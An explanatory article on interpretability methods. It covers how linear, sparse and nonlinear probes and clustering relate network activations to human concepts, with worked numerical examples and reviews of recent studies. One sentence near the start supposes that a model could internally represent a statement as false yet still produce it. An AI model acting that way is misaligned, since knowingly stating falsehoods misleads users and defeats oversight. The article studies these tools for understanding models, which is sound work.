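# Matching neural network activations to human concepts with probes and clustering

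## Activations, concepts and what it means to match them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, an image or a chess position, into an output through many simple calculations on numbers. Anyone with access to the network can look up all of these numbers, but they come without labels. Probing and clustering are two ways to relate them to ideas that people already have words for, such as "past tense", "stripes" or "the queen can be captured". A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a human label from the numbers inside a network. Clustering sorts the numbers into groups without labels, and researchers then check whether the groups match human categories.

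*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) argues that if a strong network's internals don't resemble human concepts, people will have little hope of understanding a faithful explanation of its decisions.

### From a sentence to activations

Neural networks compute in layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes the basic kind of layer as $x \mapsto \sigma(Wx+b)$. The layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, adds a constant vector $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each coordinate. Training sets the values of $W$ and $b$. Each coordinate of the result is a neuron, and the whole vector a layer computes for a given input is an activation. An activation with $n$ coordinates is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, called the activation space, which is why people in this field talk about directions and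 distances.

Language models add a complication because they handle text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predict the next one. Levine gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". If each of its five words is one token, the model first replaces them with five vectors, one per position, which then pass through the layers side by side.

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. The layers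 between them, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, process each position separately and contain what people usually call a language model's neurons. At the end, a linear map turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

The sentence should continue with "are", since the subject is "keys". But the model predicts the next word from the last position, which holds the singular noun "table", so attention has to move information about "keys" there first. A researcher looking for "plural subject" inside the model therefore has to choose a position as well as a layer, since the concept may be easy to find in some places and absent from others. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so reading the residual stream once after each layer gives 480 activations for these five words.

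Networks outside language can be simpler in this respect. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, takes in a whole board position at once, and each of the 20 layers that McGrath and colleagues studied yields a single activation of 16,384 numbers.

### What counts as a human concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that people specify in advance and that assigns a number to every possible input, $c: \mathbb{R}^{d_0} \to \mathbb{R}$, where $d_0$ is the size of the input. Their simplest chess example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others return scores, such as how mobile one side's pieces are relative to the other's. They took many of these functions from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more. For the sentence about the keys, the function would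 return 1 if the grammatical subject is plural and 0 if it is singular.

The function does not depend on the network, so researchers can compare it with activations from any layer, stage of training or model. Aligning activations with a concept means finding some structure in them, such as a direction or a group of points, that varies with the function. This sense of "align" is unrelated to the more familiar one, in which an aligned AI behaves as people intend. For example, a model could have a clear internal marker for "this statement is false" and still produce false statements.

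Under this definition, any function counts as a concept, including ones no person has ever had in mind. The definition is also rather narrow, because it leaves out how a person understands a concept. Stockfish's formula for king safety, for example, differs from a grandmaster's sense that a king is safe, so a match with the formula is evidence that the network represents the formula, but not necessarily the grandmaster's sense. McGrath and colleagues say that the fit between a network's representation and a person's mental model of a concept remains an open problem.

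The board already determines whether a player has both bishops, and the network computes every activation from the board. By a basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about the concept than the input did. Layers can only lose information or rearrange it. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted photograph, which contains everything the original did but is unrecognizable to someone looking at it. On this view, a layer contributes by putting information in a form that a limited reader can use, so saying that "the activations contain the concept" means little unless we specify the kind of reader.

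### Directions and crowding

The usual reader is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. This choice is motivated by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that activations decompose into separately understandable features and that each feature $f_i$ has its own direction $W_i$. An activation in which two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ is then the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". A network may need many nonlinear steps to compute a feature, such as whether a subject is plural, but under the hypothesis it stores the result linearly.

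This is reasonable to expect because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Still, a "feature" in this hypothesis is not the same as a human concept. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to define features as properties that people can understand, because a network might represent something about protein folding that no one understands yet. So the hypothesis could be true even if a given concept from a grammar book has no direction of its own. The concept might be a blend of several features, or correspond to none of them. The claim that features lie along directions also has exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which some understandable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

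According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because, although a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

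Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

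In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, a reading along feature 2's direction gives 0.31 although feature 2 is absent. If both are present with strength 1, a reading along feature 1's direction gives 1.31, which is the case Levine works through. A real activation space has far more dimensions and the overlaps can be much smaller, but a measurement along one concept's direction still picks up traces of others.

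Researchers dispute how far this describes real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy models. Much of the original motivation was the observation that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and work published in 2026 has challenged the usual interpretation of that observation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In October, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of InceptionV1,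 the image model on which much of the early work relied. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, nearly all the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. The essay also covers language models, and its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that people can describe MLP neurons concisely and predict when they fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

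*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

This dispute matters less for probes and clusters than it might seem. A single neuron is one direction in activation space, so a probe that reads directions can find a concept whether one neuron represents it or a thousand do. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream, which has no neurons in this sense. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model would behave identically. Crowding also seems harder to avoid there. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that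 one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and that dozens of such layers share the same stream. Even if every neuron represented exactly one concept, some of their outputs would have to overlap.

### Two routes, and how they can disagree

In probing, a researcher picks a concept, labels some inputs with it, and looks for a direction or some other rule that recovers the labels from the activations. Clustering first groups the activations by similarity, and a researcher then looks for a human label that fits each group. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) classes both as methods that relate a model's inputs to its internal states, but they can lead to quite different conclusions about the same activations.

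Suppose a researcher collects the activation at the last word for many sentence openings of four kinds: "The keys on the table", "The key on the table", "The judges in the court" and "The judge in the court". Let each activation have just two coordinates, so that it can be plotted. The first is about +5 for household sentences and −5 for courtroom ones. The second is about +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular.

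A linear probe for "plural subject" can use only the second coordinate and classify every sentence correctly. An algorithm that sorts the same points into two groups by distance produces a household group and a courtroom group, because "keys" is 2 units from "key" but 10 from "judges". Each group is half plural and half singular, so no one would label either of them "plural".

Both results are correct. Clustering groups points by whatever accounts for most of the distance between them, while a probe finds whatever separates the labels it was given, even if that is a small part of the activation. So the lack of a "plural" cluster is weak evidence that grammatical number is missing, and a perfect probe doesn't show that number is prominent. Someone who trained only the number probe would not have learned that topic dominates this space. The clustering result also depends on how many clusters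 are used. With four, each cluster would be entirely singular or entirely plural, but the plurals would be split across two clusters.

Researchers have clustered activations since at least 1990, when Jeffrey Elman found that nouns and verbs fell into separate groups in a small network trained to predict the next word. Other researchers started from labels. In 2015 Arne Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict the grammatical properties of words from their vectors. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio attached a linear classifier to each layer of image networks to see how easily the classes could be told apart at different depths. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes how this method trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images that show, say, stripes from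 those of images that do not, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the direction for "stripes". Researchers can then measure whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". These methods all require labelled examples. Ghorbani and colleagues later partly removed that need for image networks by cutting pictures into segments and clustering the segments, though a person still had to look at each cluster to say what it was. From about 2020 researchers were also clustering the activations of transformer language models.

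Whichever route produces a match, the evidence for it has to answer four questions, which the sentence about the keys can make concrete.

- Is the concept decodable? That is, can a stated kind of probe predict it from activations on examples that were not part of the probe's training? A success here establishes that the information is available in that form, and no more.
- Is it the intended concept? If the nearest noun agreed with the subject in every training sentence ("the keys on the tables", "the key on the table"), a probe could score perfectly by tracking the nearest noun. "The keys on the table" would expose it.
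- Does the network use it? A direction that predicts plural subjects may play no part in the choice between "are" and "is". One test is to add a vector to the activation and see whether "are" becomes more likely. Levine treats the direction for reading a concept and the vector for pushing the model towards it as different mathematical objects, and relating them takes a further assumption about the geometry of the space.
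- Does the match last? A direction that someone found with one set of sentences, in one version of one model, may or may not work on new sentences, after further training, in another model, or a hundred turns into a conversation.

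## How linear probes detect a concept

Researchers usually test whether a concept is decodable by fitting a linear probe to some labelled activations and measuring how well it predicts the labels of others. They fit the probe with ordinary statistical methods. The meaning of a good score depends mostly on choices such as which examples and tokens to use and how much the test examples differ from the training examples.

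### The procedure

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) follows the typical steps to build probes for six concepts from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral judgement into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty.

1. Choose inputs and labels. Each concept had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. Without the matching, a probe could succeed by noticing that the moral sentences were longer.
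2. Choose a layer and a position. The model, OLMo-2 1B, has 16 layers, and each got its own probe. For the position, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations of all the tokens in a sentence. For "The keys on the table", the last token would be a natural choice.
3. Extract the activations. One run of the model per sentence gives a vector of 2,048 numbers at every layer. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.
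4. Fit the probe, here on 32 of the 40 pairs.
5. Test it on the remaining eight.

In step 4, the probe gives each activation $h$ a score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant. A positive score is a prediction that the concept is present. (For a concept with several possible values, $w$ becomes a matrix with one row per value.) Logistic regression, a standard way to choose $w$ and $b$, turns the score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so that a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. It then looks for the weights that minimize the loss

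$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the concept and 0 if not. For each example only one of the two terms survives, and it is the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label costs 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Training moves $w$ a little at a time, and each example pulls it by an amount proportional to $(y_i - p_i)h_i$. Examples that the probe already gets right with confidence hardly pull at all.

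There is a simpler method that needs no training. Take the average activation of the positive examples, $\mu_+$, and of the negative ones, $\mu_-$, and set

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad b = -\,w \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-).$$

A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average activation of the negative examples to the average activation of the positive examples, with the threshold halfway between the two averages. If logistic regression starts from zero weights, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, its first gradient step goes in this same direction. Later steps give more and more weight to the examples the probe still gets wrong.

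### Six sentences by hand

Suppose again that activations have two coordinates, with invented values. The first mostly tracks topic (household or courtroom), and the second tracks whether the subject is plural.

| Opening | Activation | Plural? | Score with $w=(4,4)$ | Score with $w=(0,4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys on the table | (5, 2) | yes | 28 | 8 |
| The cups on the shelf | (4, 3) | yes | 28 | 12 |
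| The judges in the court | (−3, 1) | yes | **−8** | 4 |
| The key on the table | (1, −2) | no | −4 | −8 |
| The judge in the court | (−3, −1) | no | −16 | −4 |
| The lawyer in the court | (−4, −3) | no | −28 | −12 |

The plural activations average (2, 2) and the singular ones (−2, −2), so the difference of means is $w = (4, 4)$, with $b = 0$. "The keys on the table" scores $4 \times 5 + 4 \times 2 = 28$. "The judges in the court" scores $-12 + 4 = -8$, so the probe misclassifies it as singular. This happens because two of the three plural sentences are about households and two of the three singular ones are about courtrooms, so half of the direction reflects topic.

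Logistic regression would fix this, because its loss is 1.34 for $w = (4,4)$, nearly all of it from the judges, but only about 0.006 for $w = (0,4)$, which ignores the topic.

The difference of means has an accuracy of five out of six. Researchers also often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It needs no threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5. Here there are nine such pairs, and only one is in the wrong order, because the judges (−8) score below "The key on the table" (−4). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89.

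Doubling the second probe's weights to (0, 8) lowers the loss further, to about 0.0001, and doubling them again lowers it again. Whenever a probe can separate its training examples perfectly, the loss has no minimum and the weights keep growing for as long as training lasts. Researchers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$ to the loss, which shrinks all the weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. An L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$. It pushes small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones, so many weights end up at exactly zero and the probe uses only a few coordinates. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on examples not used for training or testing. A penalty can also be too large. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, a very heavy L2 penalty turns the direction back towards the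 difference of means, and the probe again classifies the judges as singular.

### More dimensions than examples

Perfect separation is normal in real activation spaces, and it can happen even if the labels are nonsense. In $d$ dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, provided they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). A probe that scores exactly +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one must satisfy one linear equation per example, with $d+1$ unknowns (the $d$ weights and the constant). Because there are no more equations than unknowns and the points are in general position, a solution always exists.

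On a flat page, this means that a straight line can separate any three points that aren't in a row, however they are labelled. A line can't always separate four points, for instance when opposite corners of a square share a label. But OLMo-2 1B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, and Reblitz-Richardson fitted each probe to 64 sentences. A probe would have reached 100% accuracy on those sentences even with random labels. With 4,098 examples, twice $d+1$, half of all possible labellings would still be separable.

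Training accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that a probe has detected a concept, so the probe has to be judged on test examples. All six moral probes reached 100% accuracy on held-out sentences at some layer, which would not happen with random labels. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, though, the test sets had only 8 to 16 sentences, and a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Choosing the best of 16 layers also inflates the reported accuracy.

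How the test examples differ from the training examples also matters. If a researcher shuffles all the sentences and sets a fifth aside for testing, the test set has the same topics, authors and quirks as the training set. A probe that partly relies on topic, like the difference of means above, can still do well. A stricter test holds out whole topics, for example by fitting the probe on household sentences and testing it on courtroom ones. Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out whole sources. With five collections of text, the researcher fits on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each collection has been the test set once. The lowest score deserves as much attention as the average, because a shortcut that works in four collections may fail only in the one that lacks it. A low score may mean that the probe learned a confounder or that the model represents the concept differently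 in that kind of text.

### Turning a passage into one vector

A passage of 400 tokens has 400 activations at each layer, but the probe takes a single vector. The rule for combining them is called pooling, and most published work uses the last token or the average without trying anything else. Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The 37,693 passages were mostly 300 to 500 tokens long, with about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages per concept. The scores come from splitting those passages into five parts, fitting on four and testing on the fifth in turn. Some of the results, averaged over concepts and models:

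| Pooling rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average within four equal chunks, then average the chunks | 0.780 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.770 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| First token | 0.502 |

A probe's score on the first token is a useful check because it should be at chance. The first token is a start marker, identical in every passage, and these models compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so the first token's activations can't hold any information about what follows.

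Agarwal concludes that the chunk rule is the best default and that the last token is significantly worse, but the top of this ranking may not deserve that much confidence. The chunk rule averages four chunk averages, which gives the same vector as averaging all the tokens when the passage's length is a multiple of four, and nearly the same vector otherwise. Yet the table shows a gap of 0.010 between these two rules, so the gap of 0.016 between the chunk rule and the last token is weak evidence that the last token is worse.

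The choice of pooling rule can matter a great deal for a single concept. One of the 17 concepts was conditionality, meaning whether a passage contains conditional statements. On Llama, averaging the last four tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75 and using the last token gave 0.69, but averaging all tokens gave 0.42 and the chunk rule gave 0.49. This is an exception to Agarwal's statement that the chunk rule beats the last token on every concept of middling difficulty. It makes sense to try a few rules for each concept on validation data.

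The benchmark also compared four ways of finding the direction. Difference of means, which needs no training, averaged 0.737 and logistic regression averaged 0.731, so the simpler method did at least as well on real data. This is less surprising when the classes are balanced and there are more dimensions than examples, because logistic regression can then easily fit chance patterns in the training set. The worst of the four methods scored 0.591, so the choice of method affected the score about nine times as much as the choice between the chunk rule and the last token.

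The differences between concepts were larger still. Six concepts were easy to detect. Planning and depression averaged above 0.95 across all the pooling rules, and academic tone, bureaucratic style, code documentation and narrative also scored near the top. Agarwal describes five others as near chance, including causation (0.39), hedging (0.41), contrast (0.41) and legal formality (0.41), and attributes their low scores to the models not representing them well at the chosen layers.

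With this many examples, 0.39 is clearly below chance, since the probe ranks a negative passage above a positive one about 61% of the time. The more likely cause is how the negatives were made. For all five concepts, they are copies of the positive passages with the marker words removed or replaced, so a text with "because" has a twin without it. If one twin is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe with thousands of weights can in effect recognize the passage and give the second twin the first one's label, which is always wrong. Keeping twins in the same set, as Reblitz-Richardson did, would show whether this happened.

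For four of the six easy concepts, the positive and negative examples come from different sources. The positives for academic tone are abstracts of research papers, and the negatives are Reddit posts. For bureaucratic style, they are bills from the US Congress and Yelp reviews. A probe could separate the bills from the reviews without detecting bureaucratic style, so much of the ranking from easy to hard could reflect how the dataset was put together.

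### Reading the weights

Most studies report a probe's accuracy and discard its weights. Reblitz-Richardson kept the weights of six probes for moral concepts such as care and fairness, scaled each concept direction to length 1, and measured the cosine between each pair. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model represented only that a text is morally loaded, because all six probes would find the same direction, and close to 0 if it represented the concepts as unrelated.

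The average cosine similarity between the moral directions at layer 7 was 0.26, an angle of about 75°. This is more overlap than chance would suggest, because random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Six probes built in the same way for non-moral concepts such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality averaged 0.013, although each reached perfect accuracy. The moral directions therefore share something but are mostly distinct.

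The cosine between two concept directions depends on the comparison sentences and the method as well as on the model. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one common pool of neutral sentences instead of a matched set for each, their average cosine rose to 0.53, because every probe then contained the same "not one of the neutral sentences" component. For the moral concepts, the average cosine was 0.41 with difference-of-means directions and 0.22 with probe weights. It is also unclear whether what the moral concepts' directions share is moral at all. It could reflect emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotional and the study had no matched set of emotional but non-moral sentences to rule that out.

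Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the concepts fall into two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. The directions showed no sign of this grouping. But the test was very weak, because there are only ten ways to split six concepts into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have given a p-value of 0.10. The most consistent pairing, at 10 of 16 layers, was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

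A further study tested whether the direction for a moral dilemma is a mixture of the directions for the two concepts it sets against each other. Across 300 short dilemmas, about 12% of the dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by its two concept directions, compared with 4% for planes spanned by unrelated pairs. The two concepts contribute to the dilemma's direction, but most of what separates a dilemma from a neutral sentence lies outside that plane.

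Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer a reason why weighted sums can detect even structured concepts. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so if an activation were just a sum of one vector per word, no probe could tell who does the seeing. They hypothesize that the model takes the tensor product of each word's vector $f_i$ and a vector $r_i$ for its role, such as subject or object, and adds up the products, $h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$. If the role vectors are linearly independent, then for each role there is a vector that cancels all the others. Multiplying $h$ by that vector recovers the word in that role, and a linear probe can do this because the operation is linear.

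They fitted this formula to sentences of the form "the *subject* will *verb* the *object*", with 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained over 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models, and over 90% in three models built to produce sentence vectors. Probes derived from the fitted formula did about as well as probes trained in the usual way. The sentences all follow one template, unlike ordinary text, but the result suggests how a probe could detect that the subject is plural, and not merely that the sentence contains a plural noun.

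### Probing single neurons

A sparse probe can give non-zero weight to at most $k$ coordinates, whereas the probes so far can use all of them. The coordinates are usually neurons in an MLP layer, since the residual stream has no neurons. Trying every set of $k$ neurons quickly becomes impossible, so researchers first rank the neurons, for example by the difference in their average activation between positive and negative examples, and fit a probe to the top $k$. They then raise $k$ step by step to see how many neurons the readable information is spread across.

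With $k = 1$, the probe is a threshold on one neuron, and it tests whether that neuron can detect the concept by itself. Such a probe has little freedom to fit noise, but searching many neurons for the best one makes overfitting more likely. For example, given five positive and five negative examples, a neuron unrelated to the concept ranks the ten in random order and has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly. In a layer of 10,000 such neurons, about 79 would do so by chance. With 32 examples of each kind, perfect separation by chance is very unlikely, but the selected neuron still has to be tested on new examples.

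In 2023, researchers who systematically applied sparse probes to language models found clear cases of neurons dedicated to one concept. They found equally clear cases of superposition, where a concept was readable only from several neurons together. A $k=1$ probe, which reads a single neuron, can't show how common dedicated neurons are, because it tests only for a concept chosen in advance. If a neuron fires on both plural subjects and recipes, it will pass a test for plural subjects as long as the test contains no recipes.

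The work on neurons from late 2026 instead starts with a neuron and looks for the concept it matches. It counts "neuron poles", where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that marks one thing when strongly positive and another when strongly negative counts as two. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, with older tools and an older model.

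Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so anyone using it as a detector would face the same choice in setting the threshold. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on the rest of the network when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, which partly justifies concentrating on strong activations. In their tests, a language model that had read a short description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the passages it had to rule out were random text. This is much easier than distinguishing passages about the *Titanic* from passages about other shipwrecks.

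The comparison set matters in another way for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks. The neurons in a sub-network can look unusually selective on the tokens it receives. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a clustering algorithm instead of the model's own router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, or published its planned test of the 90% figure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

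Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, but a neuron with a single contribution can still be a poor detector, as one of their examples shows. The neuron, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A probe reads only the activation, so someone using this neuron to detect text about password cracking would get false positives from text about the Gospel. The standard automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

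In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. They picked the neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better detector for someone who already has labels, and neurons are most attractive where labels are scarce.

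## What nonlinear probes add

A linear probe adds up a separate contribution from each coordinate, so it fails when the meaning of one coordinate depends on another. Subject-verb agreement is an example. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, where $a$ is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and $b$ does the same for the verb. The correct phrases "the keys are" and "the key is" lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the incorrect phrases "the keys is" and "the key are" lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

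The two correct openings sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them from the other two. A linear probe gives each corner the score $w_1a + w_2b + c$. The weights cancel when the scores of opposite corners are added, so each pair sums to $2c$. A perfect linear probe would need a positive sum for the pair where $a$ and $b$ are equal and a negative sum for the other pair. Since the sums are the same, a line gets at most three corners right. The product $ab$ is +1 where $a$ and $b$ are equal and −1 at the other two corners, so a probe that can multiply gets all four right.

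This pattern is called exclusive-or, because the words disagree when exactly one of them is plural. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, embedded such a square in a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe scored 0.501, where guessing gives 0.5, and more data would not have helped it. A quadratic probe scored 1.000.

### The main families

A quadratic probe gives a weight to every product of two coordinates, as well as to each coordinate:

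$$s(h) = h^\top Q h + w \cdot h + b.$$

The matrix $Q$ holds the weights of the products. A low-rank probe keeps only a few products, but each is a product of two linear readings:

$$s(h) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \alpha_r\,(u_r \cdot h + p_r)(v_r \cdot h + q_r) + w \cdot h + b.$$

With $R = 1$, the probe projects the activation onto two directions and multiplies the results. For agreement, these could be the directions for the subject's number and the verb's number.

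A small neural network can also serve as a probe. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Two hidden units are enough for the square with corners at $a, b = \pm 1$, since $\max(0, a+b) + \max(0, -a-b)$ equals 2 at the corners where $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and 0 where they have opposite signs.

Kernel probes compare a new activation $h$ with the labelled examples $h_i$. The score is $s(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(h_i, h) + b$. A common choice for the kernel $k$ is $e^{-\gamma\|h_i - h\|^2}$, which is close to 1 for nearby activations and close to 0 for distant ones. In 2022 Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar used kernels to generalize concept activation vectors to concept activation regions. A region can have a curved boundary or consist of several separate patches, so the examples of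 a concept don't all have to lie in one direction. But a region has no single weight vector that researchers could compare with those of other concepts or add to an activation.

Apart from kernel probes, whose size depends on the number of examples, these families differ greatly in size:

| Probe | Parameters for $d$ coordinates | For $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d+1$ | 4,097 |
| Quadratic, one product ($R=1$) | $3d+4$ | 12,292 |
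| Network with 128 hidden units | $128(d+2)+1$ | 524,545 |
| Full quadratic | $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ | 8,394,753 |

A full quadratic probe, with its 8.4 million parameters, can fit random labels even more easily than a linear one. It is also slow to train. Lee and Kondor probed a small language model with 512 coordinates for singular versus plural. The full quadratic probe took 44 minutes and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.917, while the linear probe took 38 seconds and reached 0.919, so including products of coordinates did not improve accuracy. With 768 coordinates, the quadratic probe exceeded the computing budget.

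If the concept really is a product of two readings, a low-rank probe can capture it with far fewer parameters than a full quadratic probe. In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor encoded the width and height of a rectangle in 64 dimensions and trained probes to predict its area. A linear probe explained 85% of the variation. A probe with one product explained 98% and used 196 parameters, compared with 2,145 for the full quadratic.

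### Whether the network or the probe does the work

The data processing inequality implies that layers can't add information, so probing would tell researchers very little if a probe could be any function. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that two representations connected by a one-to-one map would then be equally useful. Such a probe could, for example, recover the sentence from the activations and parse it from scratch.

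What probes can usefully measure is how easy the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed probes. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average loss, in bits, that any of them can reach when predicting the concept $Y$ from the activation $X$, and let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ be the lowest loss without the activation. The usable information is the difference,

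$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

When all four corners of the agreement square are equally common, the best linear probe gives every corner a probability of 50%, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. For quadratic probes it is 1 bit. If the network's next layer computes $ab$ and stores it in its own coordinate, the usable information for linear probes also rises to 1 bit, although the layer contains no new information about the sentence. Usable information can therefore increase from layer to layer, unlike information in the ordinary sense.

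If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only weak probes, they can miss a concept that later layers could easily use. But a powerful probe may compute the concept itself, leading the researcher to mistakenly attribute it to the network.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of a nonlinear probe computing a quantity itself. The model, PatchTST, forecasts series such as electricity use. Its first step is a linear map that turns each stretch of 16 readings into a vector, usually of 128 numbers, without losing information. A small neural network trained on these vectors predicted quantities such as volatility as well as one trained at any later point in the model. PatchTST has only re-encoded its input at this stage, so the probe must have computed the volatility from the readings. Linear probes improved only after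 the feed-forward layer (the MLP), where PatchTST seems to put volatility into a form that a weighted sum can recover.

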